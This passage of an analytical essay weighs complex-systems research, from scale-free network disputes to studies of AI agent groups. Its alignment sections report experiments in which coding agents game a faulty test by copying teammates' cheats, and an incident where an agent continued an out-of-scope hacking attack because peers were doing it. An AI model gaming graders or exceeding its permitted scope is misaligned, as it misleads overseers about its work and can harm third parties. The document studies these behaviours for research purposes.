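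| Evidence | What the network's lists had to show | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither of the next two conditions | 49% |
| Super-weak | In at least half, no other curve fits better | 46% |
| Weakest | In at least half, a power law is plausible | 29% |
| Weak | As "weakest", with at least 50 nodes above the cut-off | 19% |
| Strong | As "weak" and "super-weak", with γ between 2 and 3 in at least half | 10% |
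| Strongest | As "strong", but in at least 90%, with no better curve in 95% | 4% |

A log-normal curve fitted at least as well as the power law in 88 per cent of the networks. Such a curve can also have a long tail, but it is not scale-free. No social network reached either of the two highest grades, but 28 per cent of technological networks did.

Barabási had already replied to the preprint in March 2018, arguing that a pure power law appears only in idealised models. By 2001, theorists had shown that real processes, such as old nodes disappearing, make the distribution depart from a pure power law in predictable ways. The preprint found that about half of the networks favoured a power law with a cut-off at the top, and he took this as confirmation. But a power law with a cut-off includes the pure power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse. Fitting better than the pure power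 law also doesn't show that it fits better than the log-normal.

His objection to the grading was stronger. In a citation network, the number of citations papers receive follows a power law, but the length of their reference lists does not, because journals limit it. The irrelevant list of reference counts could therefore disqualify the network. He also pointed out that when Broido and Clauset tested simulated networks grown by preferential attachment, none got the top grade, while about half of the purely random ones passed as "weakest". Passing random networks inflates the number of scale-free networks, so only the first error helps his case. The published paper includes a check in which a network needs only one suitable list to qualify. The simulated networks then pass, and the share of real networks in the top grade rises to 18 per cent. That figure is probably fairer than 4 per cent,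 but it is still far from universal.

Other replies changed the definition of a scale-free network. According to *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), Voitalov and colleagues allowed departures from the power law among nodes with few links and found that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare". Holme described two camps, one that thinks of scale-free networks as ideal objects of unlimited size and one that applies the term to the finite networks in the data. He noted that if nobody recorded a network's growth, it is strictly impossible to infer how it grew and project that growth to infinity.

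The measurements also remain unsettled. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) applied two fitting methods to 3,440 lists of node degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. For 10.6 per cent of the lists, one method gave a power-law exponent γ above 3, which implies that the variance stays finite, and the other gave one below 3, which implies that it does not.

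This record supports both sides of Habryka's argument. Clauset was affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute when he published the test, so a severe critic of the field's most prominent generalisation came from inside the field. Researchers also share the data and still use them. But they have argued for years over what "scale-free" means, which is the sort of trouble Habryka expected where people lack common standards. Barabási named a test that could refute his mechanism. With records of when each link formed, researchers can measure whether well-connected nodes gain links faster. His broader claim about the shape of the curve is harder to refute if it allows exponents from 2 to 8 and several kinds of correction.

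Some weaker generalisations have held up. Dutta, Ray and Clauset (2026), in *Scaling laws in empirical networks*, compared 254 networks and found that the average number of steps between two nodes rises only slowly with size. A tenfold increase in size adds about 0.6 steps in social networks and about 1.4 in biological ones. Randomising the links while preserving the number at each node reproduces much of this pattern, so the similarity doesn't require a deep mechanism common to social and biological networks.

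### Who gets the credit

The commenter who praised complexity economics was unsure how much of it would have happened without people who call themselves complexity scientists, but thought such people had been important in arguing for it. There is evidence for both points. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the first agent-based model of a whole economy built on real data to Bergmann in 1974, ten years before the Santa Fe Institute opened. Pichler and colleagues adapted their model from studies of natural disasters. In network science, researchers had known since the 1960s that citations follow a power law. But agent-based macroeconomics took off only about thirty years after Bergmann's model, so an idea can have little effect for a long time until someone promotes it.

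Another commenter regarded the field as physics applied to new objects and said that nobody could show a contribution distinct from physics. If the field is just applied physics, Habryka can't fairly count the lack of a distinct contribution as a failure. But the field may have contributed as much by giving researchers jobs as by producing ideas, if physics departments are as unsure about people who study markets as this commenter thought. Pichler listed the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna among his affiliations, and Farmer listed the Santa Fe Institute.

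How much the credit matters depends on the decision someone has to make. The record is moderately encouraging for a researcher deciding whether to learn agent-based modelling, who needs to know whether the method works. But a grantmaker deciding whether to trust the complex-systems label needs to know whether people who use it do better than equally able people who don't. Neither the forecasts nor the networks provide that comparison, so Habryka has little reason to give up his low prior about the label.

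Ammann declined to defend complex-systems research as a field, so she doesn't have to answer for the exaggerated claims about scale-free networks, but she also can't cite the British forecast as evidence for the field's other work. She has to defend each method on its own record, including its failures. Several teams published models of linked industries in the first months of the pandemic, so one of them was likely to come close. A fairer test would score every forecast that such models made in advance, alongside rival forecasts. One commenter wanted a similar test that applied several methods to one problem in the same computing environment, with a clear idea of what would count as a better answer. The Austrian study came closest to this, and its authors claimed only that their model could compete.

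## What complex-systems research has contributed to alignment

Ammann warns against explaining a system's behaviour by its internal workings alone, and this part of her case bears most directly on AI. Most safety tests of AI models hold the model's surroundings fixed. Testers give a single model a set of tasks, record what it does, and treat the result as a fact about the model.

Suppose fifty hospitals each use a copy of the same AI agent to order a drug. Each hospital needs 10 boxes a week, and the supplier receives 500 a week. The agent orders 10 boxes, or 30 if the supplier's stock drops below 800. A tester puts one agent in a simulation, lets the stock fall to 790 and sees it order 30. The hospital gets its boxes, so the agent passes. Then a late delivery leaves the real supplier with 790 boxes, and all fifty agents order 30 at once, for a total of 1,500. The supplier has only 1,290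 even after the next delivery, so some hospitals go short, although there would have been plenty if every agent had ordered as usual. Inspecting one agent could not reveal this fault, because the shortage occurs only when many agents increase their orders together.

Kulveit also told Filan that a model only receives text during basic training, but once people use it, its outputs can change things in the world, so it is then acting on its surroundings.

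The argument is sound, but an economist would recognise the drug shortage as a kind of bank run. Habryka could therefore ask whether complex-systems methods have led to any findings that researchers using economics, game theory or ordinary machine learning would have missed, and whether anyone builds or tests AI differently as a result.

### Conformity among language models

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested whether a group of agents can settle on an opinion that its members are biased against. They ran 50 copies of one language model, each supporting one of two opinions. At every step, their program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the others' opinions, and asked it which opinion to support. The agent had no memory, even of its own last answer. The team tried nine models, including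 small versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, and 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were harmless, such as tea and coffee.

They described the group by *m*, the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own bias. For example, a hypothetical agent with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1 picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 6 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the group supports the second.

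Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest while an outside field pulls it in one direction. The group is in balance when *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. If conformity is weak, this equation has one solution, on the side of the bias. But if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

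there is a second stable solution, in which most of the group holds the opinion it is biased against. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so the invented agents could get stuck. Once slightly more than 60 per cent of them held the second opinion, the others would tend to follow until over 95 per cent held it.

Each combination of model and opinion pair is a point on a phase diagram, which plots β against *h*, and the formula for *h_c* gives the boundary. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, more than 60 per cent of the pairs fell in the region where groups can get stuck, compared with about 30 per cent for ChatGPT. To check the boundary, the team took 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups inside the region tended to stay on that side, and groups outside it returned to the favoured one.

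The team then added stubborn agents, who never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Groups of Gemma agents that started evenly divided always came to prefer "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". Adding 35 stubborn agents reversed the opinion of a group of 50, and it stayed reversed after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The magnet equation also gives the number of stubborn agents needed to tip a group. This is about 15 for a group of 50 invented agents, and less than 10 per cent of the group for some of the real pairs.

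The team uses "misaligned" narrowly, for a group that ends up opposing the opinion it would have reached from an even start, such as agents that prefer cats but settle on dogs. The agents had only one another's answers to go on, and the team turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning where it could. Agents with evidence and a real task might conform less, although the team found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely.

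A machine-learning team could have discovered the conformity by running the groups. The physics added a way to predict a group's behavior from that of its members. Researchers can show one agent many lists, estimate β and *h*, and calculate whether a group would get stuck and how many stubborn agents would tip it. But economists had this mathematics too; William Brock and Steven Durlauf published an equation of the same form for people's choices in 2001.

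The result partly supports Ammann's warning, because a test with a single fixed list would have missed the problem. It also limits the warning, since testers can learn a lot about a group from one agent if they vary what it sees. De Marzo and colleagues want evaluations that account for groups, but they don't report that any developer has adopted their method.

### Cheating in teams of agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied programming, which is much closer to the work that companies give AI agents than opinions about cats are. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent received a problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and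 explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, and registered the design and predictions of each in advance. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and randomized which agents saw it.

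| Comparison | Share cheating without it | Share cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted cheat in the team's record, rather than only honest work | 4% | 94% |
| Having seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a fresh agent has only the first agent's notes | 32% | 39% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 2% | 44% |

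The last row comes from 12 networks in which every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. The warnings may account for some of the gap between 2 and 44 per cent, because a network with warnings has fewer cheating neighbours and fewer agents willing to copy them. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause.

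In those experiments, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer did the labelling, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still copied it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may show the agent code that works where every honest solution has failed. Agents copied cheats more often when they were labelled as accepted, which supports the first explanation, but they also copied rejected ones, which supports the second.

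An agent working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time, so a developer who tested only single agents would have been badly misled. But being in a group caused little cheating by itself, as only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 whose record was empty. When agents working alone read one extra sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Agents therefore responded to what they could read, whether or not it came from other agents. The model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

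Something similar has happened outside experiments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a reason for caution about how far agents influenced each other in such a case. Agents were unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the agents did not choose what they saw.

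Vaid's work is good evidence for Ammann's conclusion but weak evidence for the value of complex-systems research. Its theory comes from social psychology, which has long studied how people copy rule-breaking that others appear to approve of, and its method is the randomised experiment. Only the comparison of clustered and random networks is typical of network science. Cheating reached 26 per cent in clustered networks and 34 per cent in random ones, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting safety evaluators show agents the graded work of others. Developers could adopt both recommendations without knowing any complexity science.

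### Belief states inside transformers

The best case for a complex-systems method comes from using computational mechanics to study the internals of a single model. Computational mechanics is a theory of the minimal set of internal states needed to predict a process's future from its past. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

Consider a source that repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random digit. A newcomer doesn't know where in the pattern the source is, and so gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. If the first digit is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random one, and the newcomer can be sure that a 0 will follow. The three probabilities at any moment are the newcomer's belief state. If η is the current belief state and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the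 chances that the source emits *x* and moves from one position to another, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where multiplying by **1** adds up the probabilities, so that dividing by the result makes them sum to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the output of a source with three hidden states. An observer's belief state is the set of probabilities they assign to the hidden states after seeing a history of outputs. Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for some sources the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers reasoned that a transformer trained on such a source should represent the fractal in its activations, the numbers it computes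 while reading. They used linear regression to look for the triangle among 64 activations and found the fractal, including in data they had not used for the regression. It emerged gradually during training, and it collapsed to a point when they shuffled the belief states among the histories.

The researchers used a second source to test whether the model stored only its forecast of the next symbol. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the model's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). The model was therefore keeping information about later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

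PIBBSS contributed to this work. The paper lists PIBBSS as an affiliation of Adam Shai and Lucas Teixeira. Shai's later papers instead list Simplex, a research group at the Astera Institute.

Researchers have since extended the result. Ideal belief updating handles one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism handles all earlier symbols in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the best parallel approximation in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They used it to correctly predict a second, different fractal halfway through the network and the rate at which attention to earlier symbols fades. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on symbols that each combined the outputs of five independent sources. The model's activations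 settled into about 10 dimensions, the number needed to track each source separately, rather than the 242 needed to track every combination of hidden states.

These models were small and trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six existing language models long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources. The models learned to predict the letters as they read, and regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the team changed the activations to represent a different belief state, the predictions moved towards those implied by the new state.

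The high fits are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because for three of the four families of sources, the regression also did surprisingly well on strings that lacked the longer patterns. The team had picked sources that the models could predict nearly optimally, and it could not rule out that the next-letter forecast caused the effect of the team's interventions.

Ordinary language is harder. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one model write text while a hidden variable moved around a ring of eight states and slightly influenced the wording. A small model trained on the text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text where the variable jumped between states at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so training on the ring order added little. Researchers also disagree about the shape of these representations.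 *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) presents evidence that they are often curved, which would make purely linear methods inadequate.

Habryka would have trouble calling this work empty. Shai and his colleagues used computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to predict a fractal pattern and where it should appear, and they found it there. Other teams have built on the result. It is also the kind of case that would justify PIBBSS, because a theory from another field led to something that people studying neural networks had not been looking for. How much credit the theory deserves is still uncertain, since robotics engineers have long used the same belief-updating equation. But computational mechanics led the researchers to ask what shape all the belief states make together, and it is hard to see why anyone would otherwise have searched for a fractal.

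The practical benefits are less clear. For example, a developer cannot yet use belief states to check whether a commercial model is deceiving its users. However, the UK AI Security Institute awarded a grant towards the work of Balcells and colleagues, so at least one government body considers it relevant to alignment.

### Gradual disempowerment

Ammann's best-known contribution since the dialogue is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which she published with Kulveit and four others in January 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. Institutions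 that hold back from using AI will lose out to competitors. People who lose economic power will also have less political influence with which to win it back. Oil-rich states are a rough precedent, because rulers who live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less.

The main objection is that people with aligned AI would not let this happen. If each person's AI pursued that person's interests, it would warn them early and help them vote, bargain and organise to stop it. A defender can reply that good advice doesn't remove competition. An honest adviser may tell a manager to replace the staff because every rival is doing so. Großmann argues similarly that aligned individual systems can form harmful collectives. But aligned advisers could also make it much easier to negotiate and enforce agreements, which is how people usually limit this kind of competition. The disagreement is therefore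 mostly about whether institutions can adapt before people lose their bargaining power.

The feedback between institutions is a typical complex-systems theme, but the paper argues in prose and offers no model for estimating how fast the process runs or where it becomes irreversible. Economists and political scientists already study each of the links. The paper's contribution is to connect them and apply them to AI. Its defenders could make the argument testable by predicting which governments will become less responsive as their revenue depends less on people's work.

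*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report with Kulveit among its many authors, also draws on several fields. It divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which are categories from game theory. Some of the risk factors it lists, such as network effects and destabilising dynamics, are closer to complexity science.

### Running rival methods on one problem

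One commenter proposed comparing the fields more directly by applying several methods to the same problem. Ammann wanted this for AI risk, with each approach criticising the others. She admitted that the more classical arguments about AI risk had become clearer over the previous few years, while her side was "a bit behind" in stating its view clearly. *Gradual Disempowerment* partly corrected that, but nobody has yet run the comparison on an AI safety question at the scale the commenter had in mind.

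Vaid's experiments would be a good place to start. A physicist, a social psychologist and a machine-learning engineer could each look at the results for small teams, predict how much the agents in a new 256-agent network would cheat, and publish their predictions before anyone ran the experiment.

The published numbers allow a rough test of the magnet formula, in which each extra cheat in a record of fixed length adds the same amount to β(*m* + *h*). With Vaid's gpt-5.6-terra agents, one accepted cheat raised cheating from 17 to 58 per cent. From this, the formula predicts about 98 per cent for three cheats, but the actual figure was 68. The formula does better for gpt-4.1, where it predicts almost 100 per cent and the actual figure was 94, and for gpt-5.6-luna, where both figures are 100. De Marzo and colleagues fitted their formula to opinions, so its failure on one model's cheating doesn't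 refute their work. But it suggests that a formula for how agents conform in one setting may not apply in another, even though both look like following the crowd.
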